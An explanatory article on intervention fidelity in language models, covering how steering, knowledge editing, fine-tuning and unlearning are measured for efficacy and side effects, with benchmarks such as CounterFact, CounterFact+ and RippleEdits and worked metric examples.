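# Intervention fidelity: measuring whether a change to a language model does only what was intended

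## Model edits and the meaning of intervention fidelity

Intervention fidelity is the degree to which a deliberate change to a language model affects the model as intended. A language model is a program that predicts text. People who build and study these models often alter them, for example to stop a chatbot from inventing sources, to make it name the new president instead of the old one, or to find out what an internal component does by disturbing it. Any such deliberate change is a model edit, or intervention. An edit has high fidelity when it has both efficacy, which means it produces the intended change, and specificity, which means it leaves everything else as it was. A side effect is a change in behaviour that the edit caused but nobody intended.

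Efficacy is much easier to check than specificity. Whoever makes an edit knows its purpose and can write a test for it. Specificity is a claim about everything else the model does, which no finite test can cover. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) observe that, for one popular family of edits, researchers have studied efficacy widely and specificity far less.

### Weights, layers and activations

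A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

The computation passes through a stack of layers. Before the first layer, the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers, typically thousands of them) for each token in the text. Every layer then reads these vectors and adds something to them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for changing models from the inside, write the step at layer l, leaving out some rescaling, as

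x(l+1) = x(l) + attention(x(l)) + feedforward(x(l) + attention(x(l)))

The attention block brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward block works on each position separately. Researchers call the running sum x the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum, which gives the probabilities.

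An edit can change a model's weights or its activations. The weights are the entries of the matrices inside the layers. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every text. The activations, which include the residual stream, are the values the model computes for a particular text, and they last only until the computation ends. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, whatever an edit puts there at layer 10 becomes part of the input to layer 11 and every later layer.

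### Four kinds of edit

Steering acts on activations. While the model runs, the researcher adds a vector to the activation at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v the steering vector and α the steering strength. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, and setting α to zero restores the original model exactly. *Activation Addition*, an early paper on the technique, took its vectors from differences in activations between pairs of prompts. A common method now uses many prompts. It averages the model's activations over texts that show a behaviour, then subtracts the average over texts that show the opposite. For example, with two dimensions instead of thousands, suppose the activations average (2, 1) for flattering answers and (1, 3) for frank ones. Then v = (1, −2), and steering an activation of (1.5, 2) with α = −0.5 gives (1, 3), the average for frank answers.

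The recipe assumes that the model encodes a trait such as flattery as a direction in the space of activations, and that little else lies along the same direction. If something else does, steering changes that too. Steering too strongly can also move activations outside the range that the model produces by itself, and the text then degrades. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this oversteering. In related methods, researchers set activations to zero, multiply them by a constant, or replace them with activations from a different text, which is known as patching.

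Knowledge editing changes weights so that the model gives a new answer about a particular fact. Many researchers think of the feed-forward blocks as a kind of memory, in which one matrix detects a pattern (a mention of the Eiffel Tower, say) and the next writes the associated information into the residual stream. On that picture a fact has something like an address. Zhang and colleagues put the general form of such an edit as a minimisation: find the weight change, confined to a chosen part of the model, that makes

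L_target + λ · L_preservation

as small as possible. The target term measures how far the edited model still is from giving the new answer. The preservation term measures how far it has drifted from the original on a sample of other prompts, and λ sets how heavily drift counts against success. So both halves of fidelity appear in the formula, though the preservation term covers only the prompts in the sample.

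Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers start with a pretrained model, which has learned only to continue text from a very large collection, and fine-tune it to follow instructions, refuse some requests or write in a certain tone. Any of the weights may change. The difference between the weights after and before, W_tuned − W_base, contains the whole effect, and engineers sometimes treat it as a vector that they can scale or combine with others. Fidelity is hard to study here because often nobody writes down the intended change. Developers supply examples and hope that the model generalises from them as intended.

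Unlearning means changing a model so that it no longer has a chosen piece of knowledge or ability. Developers usually do this by changing weights, so the methods overlap with those of fine-tuning and knowledge editing, but unlearning differs in aiming to remove something. It is hard to show that the knowledge or ability is gone, because a model that fails to answer one question about a virus may still answer the same question when it is reworded.

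Changes to weights persist after a run ends, unlike changes to activations. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues rate the side effects of small, localised weight updates as low and those of steering as moderate. These ratings are summary judgements, not measurements. The low rating also depends on the update reaching the right weights, and they warn that weight updates too can have brittle side effects if they miss them.

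### What should change, what should follow and what should stay

*Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) gives the example of an edit that should change a model's answer to "Who is the president of Mexico?" to "Claudia Sheinbaum". Every possible prompt then falls into one of three sets. The target set contains this question and its rewordings, whose answer should change. The consequence set contains questions whose answers follow from the new fact, such as whether Mexico's president is a woman. Those answers should change too, and researchers call these changes ripple effects. The preservation set contains all other prompts, such as those about the capital of Mexico or long division, and the edited model should respond to them as the original did.

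Write f for the original model and f* for the edited one. Efficacy on a target set T is then the share of questions on which f* gives the intended answer, and specificity on a preservation set P is the share on which f* gives the same answer as f:

efficacy = (1/|T|) · Σ 1[f*(q) = intended answer], summed over the questions q in T

specificity = (1/|P|) · Σ 1[f*(q) = f(q)], summed over the questions q in P

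The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The consequence set belongs with efficacy, since someone who wants a fact changed presumably wants its consequences changed too, but papers on knowledge editing score it separately, if they test it at all. The same scheme works for steering or fine-tuning if a graded score, such as how flattering an answer is, replaces the match between answers.

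Terms vary from paper to paper, and specificity is also called locality, selectivity or isolation. The table shows the terms used in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing* and three other papers: *KLOD* (2026), on an editing method meant to preserve locality; *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2026); and *SAKE* (2025), on editing models that process sound.

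| Paper | Target question | Reworded question | Consequences | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* | reliability | generality | – | locality |
| *KLOD* | reliability | generalization | – | locality, capability |
| *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* | efficacy | generalization | portability | specificity |
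| *SAKE* | reliability | generality | portability | locality |

*Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing* measures specificity as accuracy on unrelated questions, while *KLOD* and *SAKE* measure locality as agreement with the model before the edit, whether or not that model was right. Suppose the original model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, and after an edit about Mexico it gives Canberra. The change would raise accuracy but lower agreement. Agreement is the better measure of fidelity because the edit was not meant to change the answer about Australia, and an edit that accidentally corrects one unrelated answer can also make another one wrong.

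Sorting behaviours into the sets also takes judgement. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ahsan and colleagues replaced a model's internal representation of a patient with one associated with men. The model's text about the patient switched from "Ms." to "Mr.", as expected. Its prediction of whether the patient was at risk of depression also switched, from yes to no. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, so a physician might put this prediction in the consequence set. An auditor looking for bias would put it in the preservation set and call the change a side effect. These two choices give different specificity values from the same measurements, so a fidelity figure means little unless the researchers state which behaviours they wanted to change.

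Other research uses similar phrases for different things. In clinical trials, fidelity means that staff delivered a treatment as designed, not that the treatment did only what it should. The definition in EMBRACE's *Mechanisms in Dementia Caregiver Intervention Research* (2026), a guide for researchers, also requires that people received and enacted the treatment as its developers intended. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies the term to simplified explanations of a model, which have high fidelity if they behave like the real network when a researcher manipulates corresponding parts of both. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) applies it to learned world models, which predict the results of actions for use in planning.

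### Measuring how far a model has moved

Counting matching answers is a coarse way to check the preservation set. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an edit can shift those probabilities a good deal before the most likely token changes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures the shift itself. For an original distribution p and an edited distribution q over the same tokens, it is

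KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) · ln(p(i)/q(i))

and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) before an edit and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) after it. The most likely token is the same, so a score that counts matching top predictions shows no change. The KL divergence is 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.2) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.3) = 0.236 + 0 − 0.110, or about 0.13 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Now suppose someone sees tokens drawn from one of the two distributions and has to work out which. If the tokens come from the original, each draw adds 0.13 on average to the logarithm of the odds in its favour, so after about 24 draws the odds are typically near 20 to 1. Such a shift would be easy to detect in a paragraph of ordinary length.

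KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. With the edited distribution first, the same example gives 0.16 nats. Entesari and colleagues use this order, the divergence of the steered model from the original, and sum it over every token in a response. The total therefore grows with length, so a hundred tokens at 0.16 nats each give 16 nats. Anyone comparing KL figures from two papers has to check the direction and whether each figure is per token or per response.

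The length of a steering vector does not determine how much it changes the model's output distribution, so reporting the length cannot replace measuring the divergence. Entesari and colleagues show that for a small push just before the final matrix, the divergence is approximately half the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its original probability. In the earlier distribution (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), a push that raises only the leading token's logit by 0.1 has a variance of 0.01 · 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.0021 and a divergence of about 0.001. If the push instead raises only the least likely token's logit by 0.1, the variance is 0.01 · 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.0009, so the divergence is less than half as large. Raising all three logits by 0.1 leaves the distribution unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The approximation holds for pushes near zero but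 is not guaranteed for large ones, which are the most likely to do harm.

KL divergence does not account for meaning. Moving probability from "big" to "large" counts exactly as much as moving it from "safe" to "unsafe" if the numbers are the same. A low divergence is desirable on the preservation set, but a divergence near zero on the target set means that the edit had almost no effect there.

### Combining scores

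An edit usually ends up with several scores, and readers like a single one. Imagine an edit that scores 0.99 on the target question, 0.90 on rewordings and 0.30 on unrelated questions. The ordinary average is 0.73, which looks respectable for an edit that has changed seven in ten of the answers it should have left alone. The harmonic mean of n scores is n divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

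3 / (1/0.99 + 1/0.90 + 1/0.30) = 3 / 5.45 = 0.55

The low score's reciprocal (3.33) is larger than the other two reciprocals combined, so a strong result on the target can't make up for a poor one on specificity. As any one score approaches zero, the harmonic mean does too.

*KLOD* instead uses a plain average of reliability, generalization, locality and capability as its overall score. It presents this score only as a descriptive summary and does not use it to choose its method's settings. That limited trust seems appropriate. The harmonic mean deserves only somewhat more trust, because 0.55 could equally come from three scores of 0.55, which would describe a quite different edit. Readers need the separate scores in either case. Neither kind of mean helps if one of those scores already pools behaviours that the edit affected in different ways.

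### What an average can hide

The term intervention fidelity entered work on steering because of this kind of pooling. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a paper by Raedler, Li and colleagues at a workshop of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, compared the effects of steering on pretrained and fine-tuned models. The paper studied social bias, and steering was meant to suppress stereotyped outputs. It did so in pretrained models, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype, an unexpected and unwanted effect. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning entangles unrelated behaviours in activation space. They concluded that aggregate metrics mask such side effects and proposed examining intervention fidelity instead.

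This example uses invented numbers to show how the masking works. Suppose a model is continuing a sentence about a nurse, and a researcher tracks three continuations: one stereotyped, one anti-stereotyped, and one unrelated to the stereotype. Steering changes their log probabilities as follows, with the lost probability going to other continuations.

| Invented example | Stereotyped | Anti-stereotyped | Unrelated | Mean change |
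|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Model B | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.3 |

The means are identical, so someone who reads only the last column can't tell the two models apart. In model A, the stereotyped continuation falls to about 41 percent of its former probability and the other two don't change, as the researcher intended. In model B, the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped continuations both lose about a tenth of their probability, so the balance between them is unchanged, while the unrelated continuation loses half. The edit to model B was therefore substantial but had no effect on the bias.

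The finding about fine-tuned models comes from one workshop study in one domain, so it may not hold for steering in general. If it does, tests on pretrained models will make steering look more precise than it is in use, because most people use fine-tuned models. Zhang and colleagues later adopted the term in their survey, and they cite the study when they warn about weak fidelity in steering.

Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) computed eight steering vectors, one for each axis of social bias, such as age, gender or race. With the vectors tuned on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social groups, they report average improvements of 12.8 percent on BBQ itself, 8.3 percent on a second bias benchmark, CLEAR-Bias, and 1 percent on a third, StereoSet. These figures measure efficacy, and the gain is largest on the benchmark used for tuning. By themselves, they don't distinguish a model like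 A from one that also has some of B's problem. Doing so would require knowing how each type of answer changed.

The same thing happens outside the study of bias, in multilingual mathematics. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines edits to the part of a model's activations that carries the language of the text. Some of these edits raised the share of maths problems answered correctly, but the gains were concentrated in responses that had drifted into a different language from the problem. *Beyond Accuracy* therefore uses a measure called joint accuracy, which counts a response as a success only if it is both correct and in the original language.

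An edit that improves accuracy can look worse when we count only the answers that are both correct and in the right language. Suppose, with invented figures, that before an edit 60 percent of answers are correct and 95 percent are in the right language, so at least 55 percent are both. After the edit, 70 percent are correct but only 50 percent are in the right language, so at most 50 percent are both. The edit has raised accuracy but reduced the number of usable answers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the edit that maximised accuracy also left the model with fewer answers that met the task as posed.

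## Edits to stored facts and the facts around them

Knowledge editing has the longest record of measuring specificity, and much of that work builds on *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). The paper introduced ROME, an editing method, and CounterFact, a dataset for testing it. ROME treats a feed-forward matrix as a memory that maps keys to values. It computes the key for a subject, finds a value that makes the model give the new answer, and changes the matrix so that the key maps to that value, while changing the values for other keys as little as possible.

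An older dataset, ZsRE, checked specificity with one unrelated fact per edit. GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 24.2 percent on these facts before any edit and between 23.2 and 24.9 percent after edits by seven methods. Meng and colleagues concluded that the ZsRE score was not sensitive to damage, because an edit to a fact about one physicist is more likely to affect facts about another physicist than to affect a random fact.

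CounterFact therefore tests neighbours, which are other subjects that share the edited fact's original answer. Each of its 21,919 records contains a false statement to insert, a couple of rewordings, and prompts about these neighbours. The statements are deliberately false so that a model gives them a low probability before the edit. If the model outputs one afterwards, the edit is almost certainly the cause.

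### One edit, three scores

One example edit is meant to change a model's completion of "Pierre Curie's area of work is" from "physics" to "medicine". The efficacy score tests whether the edited model gives "medicine" a higher probability than "physics" after that prompt. The paraphrase score repeats the comparison after a reworded prompt, such as a sentence about Curie's expertise. The neighbourhood score uses a prompt about another physicist, Robert Millikan, and the edit passes if "physics" is still more probable than "medicine". Each score is the share of prompts that pass, and the overall score is their harmonic mean.

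Meng and colleagues also had the edited models generate free text. After ROME's edit, GPT-2 XL's text described Curie as working with a fellow physician and as the inventor of the first vaccine. It still placed Millikan in astronomy, as the unedited model had wrongly done. Another method, MEND, uses a second network to compute the weight change. After MEND's edit, the model's text described Curie as a physicist or a medical man depending on the wording, and placed Millikan in medicine.

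The results on 7,500 CounterFact records, in percent, show the same pattern:

| Edit to GPT-2 XL | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
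| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

This version of MEND gave the new answer for neighbours almost every time, which is why its harmonic mean is so low. ROME scored less than three points below the unedited model on neighbours, which made it look very precise.

The neighbourhood score compares the probabilities of only two answers. Suppose (with invented figures) that, for a prompt about Millikan's field, the unedited model gives "physics" a probability of 0.20 and "medicine" 0.01. If an edit to Curie cuts "physics" to 0.02 and moves the lost probability to "chemistry", the prompt still passes because "physics" remains more likely than "medicine".

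### Loud facts and CounterFact+

In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used ROME to edit a smaller version of GPT-2 so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre, the edited model tended to bring Rome into unrelated text. For example, after a mention of the Louvre, it completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Mentioning the Louvre also raised the logits of related words such as "Vatican". They call this problem "loud facts". CounterFact could not detect it because its neighbour prompts don't mention the edited subject and its score depends only on the old and new answers.

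Their extended benchmark, CounterFact+, puts a statement of the edited fact before each neighbour prompt. For example, if the edit changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, the prompt begins with the statement that her mother tongue is English, followed by a sentence for the model to complete about Montesquieu's native language. The table gives the percentage of neighbour prompts that passed on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. MEMIT is a successor to ROME that spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once, though here it inserted one.

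| Edit to GPT-J | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 63 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

The unedited model also lost 20 points, so the extra sentence misleads the model even without an edit, perhaps because models rely on text they have just read. ROME lost 46 points and MEMIT 42, so a fair estimate is that the edits themselves added 26 and 22 points to the loss. MEMIT had the best specificity of the three methods on CounterFact, but plain fine-tuning had the best on CounterFact+.

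To catch shifts like the one towards "Vatican", Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also computed the KL divergence between the next-token distributions of the unedited and edited models. This covers the whole vocabulary, so researchers don't have to guess which words an edit might affect. Adding the edit sentence to the prompt raised the divergence by a factor of about 5 for ROME and 11 for MEMIT, but only 1.6 for fine-tuning. The method still depends on guessing which prompts will expose a problem. The team found loud facts by reading outputs by hand, which they acknowledge doesn't scale, and this is one reason to automate the search for side effects.

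### Fixed answers or the unedited model

By 2026 the field had many more editing methods but mostly the same kinds of score. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that these scores are flawed even before anyone edits the model. They find three faults in the way the scores compare the model's output with the dataset's answer.

The supplied answer is a poor substitute for the answer the model would have given. The model's answer may be different, or it may be the same but worded differently, such as "MIT" where the dataset has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

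A model can also score well because it is fluent, even if it doesn't know the fact being tested. A common scoring method, teacher forcing, gives the model the correct answer one token at a time and checks whether it predicts the next one. Once the model has been given "Massachusetts", it is likely to continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

Each test item is also scored only as right or wrong, although an edit can change a model's behaviour by any amount. Almost every item fails if the test requires an exact match, while almost all pass if it checks only whether the old answer still scores higher than the new one.

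To see how often this matters, they gave 2,000 questions from ZsRE's specificity set to an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Another language model judged that only about 33 percent of the responses agreed with the dataset. Exact matching accepted just 0.5 percent of those. The token-by-token score was 40.6 percent on questions where the model agreed with the dataset and 37.6 percent where it did not, so the score barely depended on whether the model knew the answer. An edited model would get these same low scores even if the edit had no side effects.

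Their remedy is to compare the model's probability distribution over the first token of its response before and after the edit. They measure the difference with KL divergence and with top-k overlap, the share of the k most probable tokens that remain among the k most probable after the edit. If the top five tokens were A, B, C, D and E and are now A, B, C, F and G, the overlap is 60 percent. The unedited model always scores 100 percent on overlap because it is compared with itself, which is not true of the older measures.

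Liu and colleagues then tested how the measures respond when an edit really does become more or less careful. They used MEMIT to insert 2,000 facts in one batch and varied λ, the weight on preserving the model's behaviour elsewhere, by a factor of 10,000. A good specificity score should fall as λ falls. All figures here are percentages for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| λ | CounterFact: old answer beats new | CounterFact: same top token | ZsRE: tokens match supplied answer | ZsRE: same top token |
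|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3 | 100 | 38.5 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 39.4 | 82.6 |
| 150,000 | 89.2 | 86.5 | 42.2 | 56.0 |
| 15,000 (usual setting) | 87.7 | 76.8 | 43.4 | 43.6 |
| 1,500 | 87.2 | 74.3 | 43.1 | 38.4 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 42.9 | 29.4 |

On CounterFact, the older score moves by less than three points across the whole range. On ZsRE, it rises above the unedited model's score, so the edits seem to improve specificity. But the share of unchanged top tokens falls at every step on both datasets, and the KL divergence rises from 0.015 to 0.552 on CounterFact and from 0.046 to 1.032 on ZsRE.

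This agreement is a little less impressive than it looks, because the penalty limits how far the edited layers drift, so almost any measure of drift ought to follow it. Liu and colleagues also concede that the strength of the penalty doesn't fully determine specificity. The flatness of the older scores is more informative. Liu and colleagues also ranked ten editing methods on both datasets and checked whether the rankings agreed, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. τ was 0.97 for the top token and 0.75 for KL divergence, but 0.28 for exact matching and −0.09 for the other older score. One method, RLEdit, scored 36.7 percent on ZsRE by token matching, close to the unedited model's 38.6, but its top token was the same as before editing on only 1.65 percent of the questions.

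The new measures also have a weakness, because a different first token does not necessarily mean a different belief. After 2,000 edits that each teach a short answer, a model may start replying "Hugo Weaving" instead of writing a full sentence. Exact matches on ZsRE rose from 0.2 to about 5 percent after editing at the usual setting, which is consistent with that explanation. First-token measures don't distinguish this change of style from the loss of a fact, another side effect that is much more serious.

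### Ripple effects

All of these scores count any change outside the target set as damage, which is wrong for the consequence set because those facts may need to change with the edit. If an edit makes a model place Rome in France instead of Italy, the model should also place the Colosseum in France, and its answer about the language spoken in Rome should probably change.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark built around such cases. It takes facts from Wikidata, a public database, and tests other facts up to two links away from the edit. The paper illustrates its six criteria with an edit that gives the musician Prince an extra sibling called Nicholas Carminowe.

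| Criterion | Fact to test | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Nicholas Carminowe's siblings | Now include Prince |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings | Now include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) | Now include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson, his full name | Now include Carminowe |
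| Preservation | Prince's existing sibling, Tyka Nelson | Still his sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother | Unchanged |

ROME, MEMIT and MEND did poorly, with average accuracies between 38 and 66 percent. Editing well-known subjects was especially hard. With ROME on GPT-J, logical generalization was 53.8 percent for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 percent for popular ones, perhaps because popular subjects have so many related facts. Meng and colleagues had already noted that ROME's edits work in only one direction, so "the Space Needle is in Seattle" and "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

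Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", instead of changing the weights. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this scored 29 points higher than ROME on average. The model could evidently infer many of the new fact's consequences from the prompt, but changing the weights didn't produce the same inferences.

When an edit fails to carry over to a related fact, it often still changes the model's answer about that fact, which is a side effect. Among 200 such failures of ROME on LLaMA, the model kept its original answer in 20.5 percent, produced something like "unknown" in 45 percent, and gave a wrong or irrelevant answer in the remaining 34.5 percent.

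RippleEdits is still in use, but its scores need careful interpretation. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model could answer beforehand, so an editor that succeeds only on easy facts gets an easier test. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) warns about this problem. It applies the six criteria to models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. Out of 100 edits, between 18 and 99 qualified for scoring, depending on the model and method, so the averages come from different sets of facts.

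*ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes another problem, similar to the first fault Liu and colleagues found in specificity scores. Suppose an edit changes which university someone attended, and the test question is which city the new university is in. If the model places that university in a different city from Wikidata, it can draw the right inference from the edit and still be marked wrong.

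### Facts that should follow and facts that should stay

An average over the six criteria combines how well an edit updates the facts that follow from it with how well it preserves other facts. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure the two separately in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. Their positive ripple rate is the share of facts needing an update that the model updated correctly. Their negative ripple rate is the share of facts the model gets wrong after the edit, among those it had right before and should have kept. Across five editing methods on GPT-J, the positive rate averaged 62.5 percent and the negative rate 64.7 percent.

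Improving one rate doesn't always worsen the other. AlphaEdit, a 2025 method that tries to confine changes to directions that other knowledge doesn't use, had a positive rate of 66.8 percent and a negative rate of 71.2 percent. GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts to plan the edit, did better on both, with 68.2 percent and 54.5 percent. But the rates are connected, because a single change to the weights produces both. Huang and colleagues found that facts that should stay the same were more likely to break when their internal representations were close to that of the edited fact. Facts that should change with the edit were more likely to do so when their representations were moderately close to it, but very close ones could fail if the facts needed different new answers. These are correlations, and nobody varied the closeness experimentally.

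The paper's own method plans the new values for related facts jointly and refuses an edit if the plan looks unsafe. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, it scored 72.1 percent on logical generalization, against 63.1 for the best rival, and 63.8 percent on preservation, against 49.7. Its edits succeeded 96.2 percent of the time instead of 99.2, partly because it refused nearly 4 percent of requests. That seems a good trade-off, though more than a third of the preservation tests still failed.

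### When nobody can say what should follow

Separating the two groups requires someone to know which facts belong in each. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is often impossible, even in principle. Suppose a model is edited to treat Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau as compatriots. They might both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and the edit gives no reason to prefer any of these. Similarly, supposing that the moon is made of cheese doesn't settle whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and lied about it. Other cases have an answer in principle, but nobody can give it with confidence. If a newly discovered animal turns out to be a vertebrate, the probability that it is venomous should change, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much.

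An edit normally comes without a source or context, and how a model should rationally respond to new information depends on what it already believed. So two models could draw different conclusions from the same edit without either making a mistake.

The Prince example shows that the difficulty affects ordinary edits too. Cohen and colleagues list his mother among the facts that should stay the same, but they also give a rule that siblings have the same mother. If Carminowe has a different mother, either at least one mother has to change or the rule no longer holds. Dong and colleagues discuss the same ambiguity with fathers. When an edit makes two people siblings, either could take on the other's father, and the two outcomes correspond to different adoptions. They write out both outcomes and let the user choose. Their method derives related facts from explicit rules and edits them along with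 the original. It raised MEMIT's logical generalization on Llama-3-8B from 18.6 to 58.7 percent, but the success rate of the original edits fell from 99.8 to 90.0 percent. A corrected version of MEMIT reached 61.5 percent on logical generalization and kept the success rate at 98.2 percent.

*EVEDIT* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) instead supplies the missing context. It defines a "deduction anchor" as the set of existing facts that remain true throughout an edit, and the "editing boundary" as everything that follows from the anchor and the edit together. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Tokyo and the anchor includes the fact that Tokyo is in Japan, the tower is now in Japan. If the anchor instead includes the fact that the tower is in France, Tokyo must be in France. Without an anchor, neither conclusion follows, and keeping every fact that doesn't directly contradict the edit leads to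 contradictions. *EVEDIT* therefore describes an event that brings the new fact about, such as a relocation, instead of stating the fact alone. Some questions still can't be decided, and the benchmark accepts "I don't know" as the right answer to these. This makes the task better defined, but GPT-3.5 wrote the events and the answers, so in practice it also determined the anchors.

Hase and colleagues' own reply is to build a world in which the consequences have exact probabilities. They generated a corpus of 204 million tokens about people and places, with dependencies such as the effect of someone's university on their likely occupation, and trained a small language model on it. A Bayesian model, which updates probabilities from counts in the same corpus, supplies the correct response to each edit. For a person s, the probability of an occupation o is

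p(o | s) = Σ p(o | u) · p(u | s), summed over universities u

For example, suppose that after an edit, a model gives a 95 percent probability that a woman attended university A and a 5 percent probability that she attended B. If 60 percent of A's graduates and 10 percent of B's are politicians, the probability that she is a politician should be 0.95 · 0.60 + 0.05 · 0.10 = 0.575.

The edited language model gave the new university correctly every time. But when an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, such as occupation, the model was right only 1 percent of the time. Accuracy on facts about other people hardly changed, so the edits would be excellent by the usual scores. Hase and colleagues tested a single editing method on a model with only 83 million parameters, so we can't infer from the 1 percent figure how larger models would behave. The result does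 show that edits can fail badly even when the correct consequences are undisputed.

The objection is right about many invented edits, and it limits what a ripple benchmark can measure. It has less force against edits that people would want to make, such as updates to reflect real events. When Lionel Messi joined Inter Miami, there was a correct answer to which league he now played in. Part of RippleEdits uses recent facts of this kind. Some consequences also follow from any version of an edit. For example, a fact about Prince is also a fact about Prince Roger Nelson. A sensible benchmark would score these consequences and leave out the example about the compatriots of Obama and Trudeau.

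### Thousands of edits in a row

Facts go out of date, so a model maintained by editing will need repeated edits. These can damage general abilities as well as neighbouring facts. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that with both MEMIT and AlphaEdit, edit success and general language ability dropped sharply after 2,000 successive edits. Editing 10,000 facts in one batch still worked, so the number of facts alone can't explain the failure. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, link the decline to gradual disruption of the directions in which the original weight matrices act most strongly.

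Newer methods preserve a model's general abilities through many more edits. In *HiEdit* (2026), Llama-3-8B declined sharply on most general tasks after 5,000 edits with earlier methods, but stayed close to the unedited model on most of them after 10,000 edits with the new method. *EngramEdit* (2026), which edits only a separate store of vectors for short word sequences, kept over 96 percent of the original average score on six tasks after 5,000 edits. The score for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing fell noticeably more than the other five. Whether a model collapses after many edits therefore depends on the method.

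A model can collapse while the usual editing scores still look normal. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 successive edits with five combinations of model and method. Three of the five fell to chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but their edit success stayed at 100 percent throughout and their scores on neighbouring facts looked normal.

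An edited model can keep its MMLU score and still get worse at judging evidence. One of the surviving combinations used a cautious form of fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-7B, and the model scored 62.75 percent on MMLU both before and after 1,000 edits. Anand then asked it about facts that no edit had touched, giving it one correct, one out-of-date and one deliberately misleading document for each question. The unedited model answered 59.2 percent of these questions correctly, and the edited one 47.1 percent. This was a stress test, since real searches seldom return such an even mix of good and bad evidence. Random changes to the weights did much less harm to this judgement at the same MMLU score, so the damage seems to come from the editing itself.

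## Checking an edit inside the model

Scores for edited facts are based on a model's answers, so they cover only the questions asked. Researchers can also inspect the activations right after an edit, before the model produces any text. This inspection is most useful when the edit is an experiment. For example, a researcher might make a model treat a singular noun as plural to see whether it then picks a different verb. If the edit also disturbs other information, that disturbance may be what changed the verb.

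### Validation probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. In many experimental edits, the researcher changes an activation until the probe's prediction changes. That probe is a poor test of the result, because the researcher designed the edit to change its prediction. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, therefore check such edits with validation probes trained separately on other data. They balance these data so that the edited property and the others are statistically independent. Otherwise a probe for one property might partly rely on information about another.

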